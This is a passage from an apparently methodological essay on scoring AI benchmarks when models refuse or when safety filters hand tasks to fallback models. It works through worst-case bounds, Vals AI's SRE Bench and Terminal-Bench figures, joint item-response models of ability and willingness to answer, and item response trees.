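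Scores for a whole system can also change with its safeguards. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and later released it again with additional safeguards. *Fable 5 is back, here's what changed*, by Mercor, the company that runs the APEX benchmarks, compares the two releases. The score fell from 69.67 to 50.33 percent on software tasks that involve diagnosing faults from the records of a running system. It fell by only 2 points on tasks that involve connecting software components, and barely changed on a separate benchmark of office work. Mercor attributes the loss to the safeguards. If that is right, the 19-point drop on the diagnosis tasks does not reflect a loss of ability.

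### What a fallback leaves out

The UK AI Security Institute explains in the documentation for Inspect that only a block by a safety classifier triggers Anthropic's fallback to a second model. If the first model declines in its own words, the second model doesn't answer, and the scorer will normally mark the reply wrong. A fallback score therefore treats provider blocks and policy refusals differently, which is another reason to record them separately.

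The substitute model may also refuse. Evaluators have used Claude Opus 5 as a fallback, and Anthropic lists it among the models that have their own safety classifiers. An evaluator can name up to three fallbacks, which Inspect tries in order, but if all of them decline, the evaluator still gets a refusal.

Finally, the switch can happen in the middle of a task. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's system card, reports that 20.9 percent of Fable 5's attempts at Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, hit a refusal and passed to Opus 4.8 partway through. The second model continues from the first model's work, so both contribute to any success and either may have caused a failure.

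### Worst-case bounds

If the evaluator knows nothing about u except that it lies between 0 and 1, full-set accuracy must lie between two bounds:

lower bound = a × c

upper bound = a × c + (1 − a)

Counting refusals as wrong gives the lower bound on the score, and counting them as right gives the upper bound. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, give this result for any outcome between 0 and 1 and note that the distance between the bounds equals the share of outcomes that are missing. If a model refuses 10 percent of a benchmark, its bounds are 10 percentage points apart.

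The results in Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) show how much this width can vary. Vals AI ran the model with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. It reports the score with their help, the score with every assisted task counted as a failure, and, for two benchmarks, the number of assisted tasks. This is enough to recover the counts.

On SRE Bench (SRE usually stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running), the fallbacks assisted on 195 of 262 tasks. The score was 22.90 percent (60 tasks) with their help and 10.69 percent (28 tasks) without it. Fable 5.1 therefore solved 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone, and the other 32 successes came from the 195 assisted tasks. The same calculation works for Terminal-Bench 2.1.

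| | SRE Bench | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 262 | 267 |
| Assisted by a fallback | 195 (74.4%) | 23 (8.6%) |
| Correct without assistance | 28 of 67 (41.8%) | 211 of 244 (86.5%) |
| Correct with assistance | 32 of 195 (16.4%) | 16 of 23 (69.6%) |
| Score with fallback | 22.9% | 85.0% |
| Score with assisted tasks as failures | 10.7% | 79.0% |
| Worst-case bounds for Fable 5.1 alone | 10.7% to 85.1% | 79.0% to 87.6% |

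On Terminal-Bench, the bounds are narrow enough to be useful. If a rival model answered every task and scored 75 percent, Fable 5.1 would be ahead of it on these tasks no matter how it would have done on the ones it refused. On SRE Bench, a rival that scored 40 percent could be far better or far worse than Fable 5.1. When both models refuse, the widths of their bounds add, so if each refuses 10 percent of the items, the bounds on the difference between their scores are 20 points apart.

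The bounds treat all results on the assisted tasks as unknown, so they don't depend on who did the work on those tasks. But they assume that Fable 5.1 attempted the 67 unassisted tasks on SRE Bench. If some of its 39 failures there were policy refusals that the model wrote itself, the upper bound should be higher than 85.1 percent.

The gap between the two published scores is a poor guide to the number of refusals. On SRE Bench, the fallbacks assisted on nearly three-quarters of the tasks but solved few of them, so the gap is only 12 points. Vals AI published both scores for two legal benchmarks, but not the number of assisted tasks. Each pair of scores differs by less than a point, which shows only that the fallbacks solved few tasks.

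Error bars don't include this uncertainty either. Vals AI reports standard errors, which measure how much a score might vary with a different sample of tasks. The SRE Bench score of 22.9 percent has a standard error of 2.6 points. Ten times as many tasks would reduce that error to about 0.8 points, but if the model kept refusing at the same rate, the bounds would still be 74 points apart. Dominitz and Manski make the same point about surveys, where adding respondents at the same response rate does not solve non-response.

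### Narrowing the bounds with assumptions

An evaluator can narrow the bounds by assuming something about u. The table shows how four such assumptions change the range for Fable 5.1 on SRE Bench.

| Assumption about the assisted tasks | Full-set accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 10.7% to 85.1% |
| Fable 5.1 alone would have solved at least as many as the runs with fallbacks did | 22.9% to 85.1% |
| Its accuracy would have been within 20 points of its accuracy on the other tasks | 26.9% to 56.7% |
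| Its accuracy would have been the same as on the other tasks | 41.8% |

The last row is the answered-only score, which treats the refusals as random. Dominitz and Manski criticize this kind of assumption. They argue that researchers often adopt it by convention, and that it makes the answer more precise but less credible. They prefer to start from the bounds and add weak assumptions one at a time.

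One objection is that bounds 74 points apart are useless, and that an evaluator nearly always knows something about why the model refused. Dominitz and Manski accept that bounds without assumptions can be unrealistically cautious, but not when researchers have little understanding of why data are missing. Evaluators are somewhere in between, since they often know which topics a filter covers but not how well the model would have done on them.

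The second row could fail even if the tested model is stronger than its fallbacks. A fallback that takes over partway through benefits from the first model's work and may try a different approach, so the pair could solve tasks that neither model would solve alone. The 20-point limit in the third row is arbitrary, and an evaluator who uses such a limit needs evidence for it.

### Were the refused items harder?

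The best evidence of whether a model refused harder items comes from other models that answered every item. If those models did equally well on the refused items and the rest, the refused items were probably no harder. If they did much worse on the refused items, the score based only on answered items is too high.

Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks with checkable results, provides an example. Its evaluators ran Fable 5 in Claude Code, which passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and recorded the switch in a separate log entry. They then separated the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone from those that Opus 4.8 had done wholly or partly. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports these pass rates:

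| Model | Tasks Fable 5 did alone | Diverted tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 with fallback | 22.8% | 17.6% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.8% | not given | 24.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 15.8% | not given | not given |

GPT-5.5's results suggest that the diverted tasks were not harder, despite the fall from 22.8 to 17.6 percent. Its pass rate was slightly higher on all tasks than on the ones Fable 5 did alone, so it must have done slightly better on the diverted tasks than on the rest.

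GPT-5.5's exact pass rate on the diverted tasks depends on how many tasks were diverted, and the published numbers are inconsistent. The article gives a refusal rate of about 35 percent, but Fable 5's three pass rates imply that about 15 percent of tasks were diverted, if the overall rate is a plain average over tasks. GPT-5.5's pass rate on the diverted tasks is about 24 percent with the first figure and 25 percent with the second. Either way, those tasks were no harder for GPT-5.5.

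Opus 4.8 passed 15.8 percent of the tasks that Fable 5 did alone, close to its 17.6 percent on the tasks it took over from Fable 5. Fable 5's lower score on the diverted tasks is therefore probably due mostly to the change of model.

The same comparison could settle part of the question about SRE Bench, where the success rate was 41.8 percent on unassisted tasks and 16.4 percent on assisted ones. Suppose a reference model answered every task and scored 40 percent on the first group and 20 percent on the second (these numbers are invented). The odds of success, p / (1 − p), fall from 0.67 to 0.25, a factor of 0.375. Fable 5.1's odds on the unassisted tasks were 28 to 39, or 0.72. Multiplied by the same factor, they become 0.27, which is a success rate of about 21 percent. Its full-set accuracy would then be:

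(28 + 0.21 × 195) / 262 = 26 percent

If the reference model had scored 40 percent on both groups, the estimate would be 41.8 percent, the same as the answered-only score. This calculation roughly approximates the Rasch model, because ability and difficulty add up on the log-odds scale in that model. An evaluator with the full response matrix should fit the Rasch model and use several reference models.

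Reference models also need checking for refusals, because they may refuse the same items. If the evaluator counts these refusals as wrong, the items will look hard when they are only sensitive. Wintermute and colleagues leave refused runs out of their pass rates, which avoids this error.

A more serious limitation is that reference models can show whether the refused items are hard for models in general, but not whether the tested model is unusually good at them. There is some reason to think Fable 5 is, because Anthropic's system card reports that Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, scores far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tasks such as developing exploits. If Fable 5's lead over other models is larger in the areas its filter covers than elsewhere, an estimate based on difficulty alone will be too low.

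A response matrix with many models also shows how refusal rates relate to accuracy on the answered items, but none of the three simple scores uses that relation.

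## Modelling ability and willingness to answer together

If AI models that refuse many questions also tend to do badly on the ones they answer, a high refusal rate is some evidence of low ability. Psychometricians use this evidence in a joint statistical model, which gives each test-taker two traits, ability (θ) and willingness to answer (ξ), and estimates both from the full table of answers and blanks.

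### Two equations for each cell

The analyst starts with the matrix R of answers and non-answers, which, unlike X, has no gaps. (If the evaluator never gave an item to an AI model, that cell belongs in neither matrix.)

The first equation is the 2PL, which gives the probability of a correct answer from θ and the item's difficulty b and discrimination a. The second has nearly the same form and gives the probability of any answer at all, right or wrong:

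P(R = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ξ − β)))

Here β measures how strongly an item deters answers, and b measures how hard it is. The two are separate, so an easy question about toxins can have a low b and a high β. *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data* (Robitzsch, 2021) sets out this pair of equations, which psychometricians call the Holman–Glas model.

Suppose an AI model has θ = 1 and ξ = 0, and faces two questions that are equally hard (a = 1, b = 0) but differ in β. The equations give these probabilities:

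| Question | β | Correct answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chemistry | −2 | 64% | 24% | 12% |
| Toxins | 1 | 20% | 7% | 73% |

The AI model refuses the toxin question six times as often, but when it does answer, it is right 73 percent of the time on both questions. This follows from an assumption called latent ignorability. It holds when, given ability and willingness, whether a test-taker answers an item does not depend on whether the answer would be correct:

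P(R | observed X, missing X, θ, ξ) = P(R | observed X, θ, ξ)

Latent ignorability is a weaker condition than missing at random (MAR), because it also allows missingness to depend on the two unobserved traits. An AI model that attempts only the toxin questions it can get right would still violate it, and the joint model would then overestimate the AI model's ability.

The last part of the joint model describes how the two traits vary across test-takers. Robitzsch uses a bivariate normal distribution, in which each trait follows a bell curve and the two have correlation ρ. He fixes the standard deviation of θ at 1 and estimates ρ and the standard deviation of ξ.

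### The likelihood

For one AI model, the likelihood of its whole row of answers and blanks is:

L = ∫∫ [product over answered items of P(X = x | θ)] × [product over all items of P(R = r | ξ)] × f(θ, ξ) dθ dξ

An analyst who drops refusals would use only the product in the first bracket. The second bracket adds a factor for every item, so a refusal counts as an observation. The function f is the bivariate normal distribution of θ and ξ, and the integrals average over all their possible values because the true values are unknown. The analyst multiplies these likelihoods over all the AI models and looks for the item parameters, the spread of ξ and the value of ρ that maximize the product.

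Refusals provide information about ability only through ρ. If ρ = 0, f splits into one distribution for θ and another for ξ, and the double integral becomes two separate integrals. The integral over ξ does not contain θ, so the ability estimates are the same as if the analyst had dropped the refusals. Robitzsch points out that dropping them is therefore a special case of the joint model, and the analyst can test it by fitting the model once with ρ free and once with ρ fixed at zero.

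If ρ is not zero, knowing an AI model's willingness changes what the analyst expects of its ability. With ξ measured in standard deviations from the average, ability among models of willingness ξ has:

mean = ρξ

variance = 1 − ρ²

The analyst can also use the fitted model to estimate how accurate the AI model would have been on the items it refused, rather than assuming a value as the simple scores require. To do this, the analyst puts the estimated θ and each refused item's a and b into the first equation and averages the resulting probabilities.

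### How much a refusal record changes one estimate

Suppose that ρ = 0.6 and that one AI model refuses far more than most, with ξ = −1.5. We treat this ξ as known to keep the arithmetic simple. The items the AI model answered, taken alone, give an estimate of θ = 0.5 with a standard error of 0.5.

An analyst who ignores the refusals combines this estimate with what is known about AI models in general, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The combined estimate is an average in which each source has a weight of one divided by its variance:

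(0.5 / 0.25 + 0 / 1) / (1 / 0.25 + 1 / 1) = 2 / 5 = 0.40

The joint model replaces the general distribution with the one for AI models of this willingness. Its mean is 0.6 × (−1.5) = −0.9 and its variance is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64:

(0.5 / 0.25 − 0.9 / 0.64) / (1 / 0.25 + 1 / 0.64) = 0.59 / 5.56 = 0.11

The refusals lower the estimate from 0.40 to 0.11. On an item of average difficulty, with a = 1, expected accuracy falls from 60 to 53 percent. If the standard error had been 0.15, the two estimates would have been 0.49 and 0.45, a difference of less than one percentage point in accuracy. The table repeats the calculation for other values of ρ.

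| ρ | Estimate with standard error 0.5 | Estimate with standard error 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (refusals ignored) | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| −0.6 | 0.61 | 0.51 |

The correction shrinks because each answered item adds information about ability, while refusals can add only a limited amount. In the Rasch model, an item adds p(1 − p) to the weight of the answers, where p is the chance of answering it correctly. This is at most 0.25, so a standard error of 0.5 requires at least 16 answered items, and one of 0.15 requires at least 178. The distribution of ability given willingness has a weight of 1 / 0.64, or 1.56, which equals the weight of about six items at 0.25 each. That weight stays the same however many questions the AI model refuses. With ρ = 0.9, it would still equal the weight of only about 21 such items.

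For a benchmark with several hundred answered questions, the joint model and an IRT model that drops the refusals will give nearly the same ability estimate if latent ignorability holds. If latent ignorability fails, the answered questions are a biased sample of what the AI model can do, and having many of them does not remove the bias.

The correction matters more when an AI model has answered few items. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 7 of 100 tasks on one of LatchBio's benchmarks, so its standard error is at least 0.76 if each task counts as one item. With the same θ of 0.5 from the answered items and the same ξ and ρ as before, ignoring the refusals would give an ability estimate of 0.32, while the joint model would give −0.16. The correction can also matter more on very easy benchmarks. If an AI model gets 90 percent of items right, each item adds only 0.09 to the information, so a standard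 error of 0.15 takes about 494 answered items.

In practice, θ shifts less than in the example, because the analyst has to estimate ξ from R and that estimate is uncertain on a short benchmark.

### How the model developed

The idea of a second trait predates its use with large assessments. According to Bacci and Bartolucci, Lord proposed in 1983 that omitted responses depend on the test-taker's "temperament" as well as on ability. *Symmetric Pattern Models* (O'Muircheartaigh and Moustaki, 1999) took a latent variable approach to unanswered items in attitude scales. Attitude scales have a similar problem, since someone who skips a question about a controversial policy may hold a different opinion from someone who answers it.

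Holman and Glas (2005), in *Modelling non-ignorable missing data mechanisms with item response theory models*, drew on that work and used the model both to correct for nonignorable missing data and to assess how far an analyst could safely ignore the missing data. They developed it for partial credit models, which handle items with several score levels, so evaluators can use it for tasks graded on a rubric as well as for right-or-wrong questions.

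Rose and colleagues brought the approach to international student assessments in 2010, using two kinds of model. One adds a willingness dimension to the IRT model, as above. The other groups the students within each country by how many items they omitted, and lets ability differ between groups. Pohl and Becker (2020), in *Performance of Missing Data Approaches Under Nonignorable Missing Data Conditions*, cite this work as evidence that treating omissions poorly can change how countries rank.

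There is also a simpler version that needs no second trait. The equation for answering is a Rasch model, so if all test-takers receive the same items, the number of items each one answered carries all the information in R about ξ. The analyst can let average ability depend directly on Z, the share of items left blank:

mean of θ = γ0 + γ1 × Z

This is a latent regression, meaning that its outcome is an unobserved trait. If γ0 = 0.2 and γ1 = −1, the expected ability is 0.2 for an AI model that refuses nothing and −0.4 for one that refuses 60 percent of the items. PISA has used this kind of regression since 2015, with the share of items a student did not reach as a predictor of ability.

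The regression is probably the better starting point for an evaluator with a modest number of AI models, because it adds one coefficient to an ordinary IRT analysis rather than a β for every item. However, it treats the observed refusal rate as an exact measure of willingness, which is a poor approximation on a test of ten or twenty items. It also can't identify which items make models less willing to answer.

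Two later papers extend the joint model in ways that suit AI benchmarks. In one of them, *Modeling Omitted and Not-Reached Items in IRT Models*, Rose, von Davier and Nagengast (2016) show that omitted and not-reached items have different statistical properties and build a model that handles both. The Holman–Glas equations assume that blanks are independent given ξ. Not-reached items violate this assumption because once a student runs out of time, every later item is blank. The same thing happens when an evaluator scores several steps of one task and a filter stops the AI model at step three. If the analyst counts the remaining blanks as separate refusals, the AI model looks far less willing to answer than it is.

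The second extension, in *Nonignorable data in IRT models* (Glas, Pimentel and Lamers, 2015), adds covariates (recorded facts about the test or test-taker) to the model for missingness. For AI models, these could include the provider, the harness and whether a classifier screened the prompts.

### Latent classes and an Italian admission test

A bell curve may describe willingness poorly, because AI models could fall into distinct groups, with a few behind a strict filter and most with no filter. Bacci and Bartolucci avoid assuming a bell curve by sorting test-takers into a small number of classes, each with its own level of ability or willingness. The double integral in the likelihood then becomes a sum over the classes, which is easier to compute.

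Their version has no ρ. Willingness is independent of ability once the model accounts for covariates such as sex and school grades, and ability instead affects answering directly. In the notation used here, their equation is:

log-odds of answering = γ1 × θ + γ2 × V − β

V is the part of willingness that is unrelated to ability. The two approaches are closely related. If θ and V both have variance 1, the correlation between γ1θ + γ2V and ability is γ1 / √(γ1² + γ2²), so γ1 = 0.75 and γ2 = 1 correspond to ρ = 0.6. Unlike ρ, γ1 can vary between items, so the analyst can see which blanks are evidence of low ability.

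Bacci and Bartolucci applied the model to 1,217 students who took an entrance test for an Italian economics faculty in 2011. The test had 36 multiple-choice items, and a wrong answer scored lower than a blank.

| Subject | Items | Left blank | Items where answering depended on ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 13 | 14.6% | 3 |
| Mathematics | 13 | 38.5% | 10 |
| Verbal comprehension | 10 | 8.9% | 1 |

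On all 14 items in the last column, more able students were more likely to answer. The model fitted much worse when the researchers removed the effect of ability on answering. They conclude that penalising a blank is reasonable on those 14 items, most of which are in mathematics, but that a blank on the other 22 is only weak evidence of the student's ability.

Ignoring the blanks would have changed many students' results. The joint model put 28 percent of students in the top ability class and 45 percent in the middle class, compared with 19 and 55 percent in an analysis that dropped the blanks. Dropping them also made some item estimates useless. For one mathematics question that only 6 percent of students answered correctly, the estimated difficulty was 119 with a standard error of 188, compared with 2.0 and 0.2 in the joint model.

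An evaluator of AI models might want to know the same thing about each subject, for example whether refusals go with low ability on hacking tasks but not on biology questions. The obstacle is the amount of data required. By the paper's formula, the admission-test model has 200 parameters, or about one for every six students. Fitting a model of that size to 200 AI models would mean one parameter per AI model, even with a benchmark of only 36 items. Bacci and Bartolucci recovered γ1 well in simulations, but those had 1,000 or 2,000 test-takers.

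None of the covariates clearly predicted the Italian students' willingness to answer, which the researchers attributed to unobserved personality. An AI model's willingness should probably be much easier to predict, since a large part of it comes from the provider's filter and the harness.

### Simulations of the three treatments

Simulations can show how large the errors are, because the researcher knows the true abilities. Pohl and Becker generated answers from 3,000 test-takers to 32 Rasch items and deleted some of the answers by a known rule. They then analysed the data by counting the omissions as wrong, by dropping them, and by using the joint model. They repeated each condition in their first study 500 times. Robitzsch ran a similar study with 1,500 test-takers, 20 items, ρ = 0.5 and 500 repetitions.

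The table gives the bias in average ability. True ability has a standard deviation of 1 in both studies, so a bias of −0.5 means the group looks half a standard deviation weaker than it is.

| Study | What determines omission | Share omitted | Counted as wrong | Dropped | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pohl and Becker | Chance alone | 10% | −0.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Pohl and Becker | Chance alone | 30% | −0.74 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
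| Pohl and Becker | Willingness | 30% | −0.93 | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| Robitzsch | Willingness | 10% | −0.14 | +0.04 | none |
| Pohl and Becker | Only wrong answers are omitted | 10% | 0.00 | +0.23 | +0.23 |
| Pohl and Becker | Only wrong answers are omitted | 30% | 0.00 | +0.96 | +0.93 |
| Robitzsch | Only wrong answers are omitted | 10% | none | +0.16 | +0.15 |

The joint model removes the bias when omission depends on willingness, as expected, because the researchers generated the data from the same equations. But dropping the omissions also gives estimates within 0.04 of the true values, even in Pohl and Becker's study, where ability and willingness correlated at about 0.9. As in the worked example, the answers provide more information about ability than the omissions do, because the average test-taker still answered more than 20 items. Citing Holman and Glas, Pohl and Becker describe dropping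 the omissions as a good alternative when the correlation is below about 0.3.

Whether to count omissions as wrong matters far more. Counting them as wrong is badly biased in the first four rows and exactly right in the last three, where the joint model hardly improves on dropping them.

These simulations may understate how much the joint model would help with AI benchmarks, because the simulated test-takers differed little in willingness to answer. In the study with a 0.04 bias, the variance of willingness was 0.40. If an average test-taker answers an item 70 percent of the time, a test-taker one standard deviation less willing would answer it 55 percent of the time, and one a standard deviation more willing would answer it 81 percent of the time. Real test-takers can differ much more: when Pohl and Becker fitted the joint model to the answers of 2,616 Italian students to 22 mathematics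 items from PISA 2012, the variance was 2.89, which widens that range to 30 to 93 percent. AI models probably differ at least as much on sensitive subjects, since some refuse nearly everything and others almost nothing.

Even so, the joint model gave nearly the same Italian average as dropping the omitted items. The students had omitted 11.7 percent of the items, and the estimated correlation between willingness to answer and ability was 0.6. Estimated average ability was −0.05 with omissions counted as wrong, 0.17 with them dropped and 0.15 in the joint model. The estimates differed most for students with many blanks, who in these data were mainly the weaker ones.

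The simulations also show that an estimate of ρ is hard to interpret. Pohl and Becker included no willingness trait when they simulated test-takers who omitted only wrong answers. The joint model still estimated correlations of 0.87 and 0.92, because weaker test-takers have more wrong answers to omit. A large ρ is therefore a sign that refusals are related to ability, but it does not show that the joint model explains them correctly.

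Ignoring omissions can bias ability estimates even when ρ is small. In another condition, test-takers omitted 15 percent of their wrong answers and 5 percent of their correct ones. The estimated correlation was 0.09, well below the 0.3 threshold, yet dropping the omissions made the estimate of average ability 0.11 too high. Test-takers also omitted harder items more often, which was a clearer warning in that case. An evaluator can look for the same pattern by comparing b and β across items.

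### Why ρ could be negative across AI models

More able students tend to be more willing to answer. The Italian PISA data show this for individuals, and Robitzsch found a similar pattern across 45 countries in the 2018 mathematics test, where countries with more missing answers tended to have lower average scores (correlation −0.48).

Across AI models, ability and willingness to answer could instead be negatively correlated (ρ < 0). A company has most reason to put strict safeguards on a model that could do serious harm, which is likely to be its most capable one, so the most able models may be the least willing to answer. This remains a hypothesis, as the studies of AI refusals described earlier did not estimate ρ.

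A few results fit the idea that more capable models refuse more. Claude Fable 5 refused many GPQA Diamond questions but did very well on the rest. In the audit by Weidener and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused more of the highest-risk prompts than the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. These are isolated cases, and there could be others that point the opposite way, such as a highly capable model with no filter.

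The sign of ρ may also depend on which non-answers the analyst includes in R. If policy refusals rise with ability and truncated replies fall with it, the two could cancel and leave ρ near zero. The analyst should therefore fit the model to each kind of non-answer separately.

Getting the sign of ρ wrong can be worse than ignoring the refusals. In the worked example, ignoring them gave an estimate of 0.40. The joint model gave 0.11 with ρ = 0.6, but would give 0.61 with ρ = −0.6. An evaluator who adopts a positive ρ from research on students could therefore underrate the strongest AI models because they have safeguards.

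Estimating ρ from the AI models themselves requires many of them. Even if the evaluator knew every model's θ and ξ exactly, 30 independent models would give a correlation with a standard error of about 0.18 when the true value is zero, so an estimate of −0.3 could be due to chance. Real samples contain less information, because models from the same company often share a filter. The estimate also depends on which AI models the evaluator chose to test. Adding twenty old, weak models without filters would lower the estimate and so change the scores of all the other models.

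A more basic problem is that a company can change an AI model's willingness to answer without changing its ability. Suppose Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which differ only in their safeguards, both had an estimated ability of θ = 0.5 with a standard error of 0.5 on the items they answered, and ρ = 0.6. If Fable 5 had ξ = −1.5 and Mythos 5 had ξ = 0, the joint model would estimate Fable 5's ability at 0.11 and Mythos 5's at 0.36, a difference due entirely to the safeguards.

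Covariates of the kind that Glas, Pimentel and Lamers describe could reduce this problem. If the equation for answering includes a term for the provider's classifier, ξ describes only the willingness that remains after accounting for it, and a strict filter no longer counts as evidence about ability. To separate the effect of the filter from that of ability, the evaluator needs a record of which filter each AI model ran behind, and some AI models of similar ability with and without the filter.

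## Describing refusal and answering as a tree of decisions

The joint model has a single willingness trait, so blocks by a provider's filter, policy refusals and abstentions all count towards the same ξ. An item response tree (IRTree) can separate them by describing a response as the outcome of a series of yes-or-no decisions, each with its own trait and item parameters.

De Boeck and Partchev (2012), in *IRTrees*, set out the general method. Each decision is a node with two branches, and a branch leads either to another node or to a response that the evaluator can record. The probability of taking the branch coded 1 at node k has the same form as the Rasch model:

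π<sub>k</sub> = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ<sub>k</sub> − β<sub>k</sub>)))

Here θ<sub>k</sub> is the test-taker's trait at that node, and β<sub>k</sub> measures how strongly the item works against that branch. To get the probability of a response, the analyst multiplies the branch probabilities on the path that leads to it. The smallest tree for missing answers has two nodes, one for whether the test-taker answers and one for whether the answer is correct:

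P(no answer) = 1 − π<sub>1</sub>

P(wrong answer) = π<sub>1</sub> × (1 − π<sub>2</sub>)

P(correct answer) = π<sub>1</sub> × π<sub>2</sub>

To fit the tree, the analyst replaces each response with one pseudo-item per node. A correct answer becomes (1, 1), a wrong answer (1, 0) and a blank (0, –), where the dash means the second decision never arose. Pseudo-items are ordinary yes-or-no data, so general regression software can fit the tree to them. But the software De Boeck and Partchev use can't estimate discriminations, so their trees have Rasch equations at every node.

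The analyst can test whether two nodes need separate traits. De Boeck and Partchev did this with a questionnaire on verbal aggression, in which 316 people answered 24 items with "no", "perhaps" or "yes". The first node separates "no" from the other two answers, and the second separates "perhaps" from "yes". If "yes" is only a stronger form of "perhaps", one trait should explain the choices at both nodes. A tree with two traits fitted clearly better than a tree with one, and the two traits correlated at only 0.39.

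### When a two-node tree equals the joint model

The two-node tree for missing answers is the joint model in different notation. Its first trait is willingness (ξ) and its second is ability (θ). For the toxin question in the earlier example, the first node gives a 0.27 probability of answering, and the second gives a 0.73 probability that an answer is correct. Their product is the 20 percent chance of a correct answer in that example's table.

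The tree model and the Holman–Glas model are identical if they use the same equations for answering and for correctness, and if the traits in both have a bivariate normal distribution with a free correlation. The pseudo-items then contribute exactly the factors in the joint likelihood. De Boeck and Partchev cite Holman and Glas's model as an application of such a tree. *Using Response Times for Modeling Missing Responses in Large-Scale Assessments* (Ulitzsch, 2019) also places tree models and the Holman–Glas model in one family.

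The two-node tree therefore depends on latent ignorability as much as the joint model does. The second node has data only for answered items, so the tree can't show whether answers to the refused items would have been worse.

If the analyst instead uses one trait for both nodes, they assume that skipping and answering wrongly are signs of the same weakness. Johansson, Savi and Hofman (2024), in *A Problem that Shouldn't be Skipped*, tested this assumption with data from 4,110 children and 386 problems on a Dutch website where children practise arithmetic and can click a question mark to skip a problem. The tree with separate traits fitted best. Children who skipped more also tended to make more mistakes (a correlation of 0.44), and problems that children often skipped tended to be hard (0.77). The study included only children who had skipped at least 20 times, so the first correlation may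 not hold for children who rarely skip.

The sign of such a correlation depends on the coding. Johansson and colleagues code skipping and wrong answers as 1, while De Boeck and Partchev code answering and correct answers as 1. A positive correlation means the same thing under either scheme, because the second reverses both codes of the first. Reversing only one code would change the sign.

### Skipped and not-reached items

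*Modeling Skipped and Not‐Reached Items Using IRTrees* (Debeer, Janssen and De Boeck, 2017) develops a tree framework for tests with both skipped and not-reached items. The test-taker and the item can each contribute to either kind of blank. A tree for such a test can have three nodes: whether the test-taker reaches the item, whether they answer it, and whether the answer is correct.

Not-reached items need special coding because the blanks after a student runs out of time are not new decisions. The analyst can code the first not-reached item as 0 at the first node and leave out the items after it. The first node then models the chance that a student who has not yet stopped will stop at each item. De Boeck and Partchev note that trees of this shape are formally equivalent to discrete survival models.

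The same coding also works for a multi-step task that a filter stops partway through. If the filter stops an AI model at step three, the pseudo-items at the first node are 1, 1 and 0, and the remaining steps add nothing, so one block is not counted as many refusals.

Debeer and colleagues conclude from simulated data that ignoring missing responses is less robust than researchers often assume. This seems to conflict with Pohl and Becker's simulations, where dropping omissions that depended on willingness left the estimate of average ability within 0.04 of the true value. The results may differ because an average over all students can hide errors for those who omitted many items. According to Johansson and colleagues, the tree in Debeer's simulations reduced bias most for those students.

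Debeer and colleagues also applied their trees to the 2009 PISA reading test. Johansson and colleagues report that in the Argentine data, weaker readers skipped more questions and the tree model fitted best. They also report that its estimates differed systematically from those of a model that included only ability.

### A four-node tree for AI models

An evaluator who has coded the cause of each non-answer can build a tree with a node for each cause. The tree below has nodes for provider blocks, policy refusals, abstentions and correctness. It leaves out truncated replies, which would need a node of their own. The table shows the pseudo-items, where 1 means continuing towards a correct answer.

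| Recorded response | Passed the filter | Accepted on policy | Committed to an answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider block | 0 | – | – | – |
| Policy refusal | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| Abstention | 1 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Wrong answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose an AI model is asked 200 questions. The provider's filter blocks 40, the model declines 16 on policy grounds and abstains on 24, and it answers the other 120, 90 of them correctly. The denominator for the rate at each node is the number of questions that reached that node.

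| Node | Questions that reach it | Outcome | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 200 | 40 blocked | 0.20 |
| Policy | 160 | 16 declined | 0.10 |
| Commitment | 144 | 24 abstained | 0.167 |
| Correctness | 120 | 90 correct | 0.75 |

The share of all 200 questions that the model answers correctly is the product of the chances of continuing at the first three nodes and the chance of being correct at the last:

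0.8 × 0.9 × 0.833 × 0.75 = 0.45

This is the score with refusals counted as wrong, and the 0.75 at the last node is the answered-only score. The rates at the earlier nodes show at which steps other correct answers might have been lost. For example, the filter stops 40 questions, as many as the model's own policy refusals and abstentions combined.

Each rate is conditional on the nodes before it. Tutz (2020), in *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models*, stresses that analysts must therefore interpret a tree's parameters locally. The 10 percent policy refusal rate applies to the 160 questions that passed the filter, which are probably milder than the 40 that did not.

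This matters if the evaluator wants to predict the score without the filter. If the other three rates stayed the same, the model would correctly answer 0.9 × 0.833 × 0.75, or 56 percent, of the questions. But if the model would have declined 30 of the 40 blocked questions itself, its policy refusal rate would rise to 46 out of 200, or 23 percent. With the same rates as before for the other ten blocked questions, it would get about six of them right, and its overall score would be 48 percent.

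The item parameters can help with this problem if other AI models receive the blocked questions. When those models decline many of the questions, the questions get a high β at the policy node, and the fitted tree predicts more refusals for the tested model too. But if filters block a question for every AI model in the sample, the data contain no information about how any model would have responded to it.

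Merging codes also changes what a node measures. If the evaluator can't separate provider blocks from policy refusals, the first two nodes become one, with a rate of 56 out of 200, or 28 percent. The trait at that node then reflects both the provider's filter and the model's own behaviour. The counts at the last two nodes stay the same.

Trees can also handle a fallback. De Boeck and Partchev describe nested trees, in which both branches of a node lead to further nodes. The first node could be whether the tested model finishes the task without help, with a separate node for correctness on each side. In Vals AI's results for Claude Fable 5.1 on SRE Bench, the model did 25.6 percent of the tasks alone and solved 41.8 percent of those, while the runs with a fallback solved 16.4 percent of the rest. The blended score is the sum of the two paths:

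0.256 × 0.418 + 0.744 × 0.164 = 0.229

The nested tree reproduces the published 22.9 percent and keeps the two success rates separate, so the fallback's answers do not count towards the tested model's ability.

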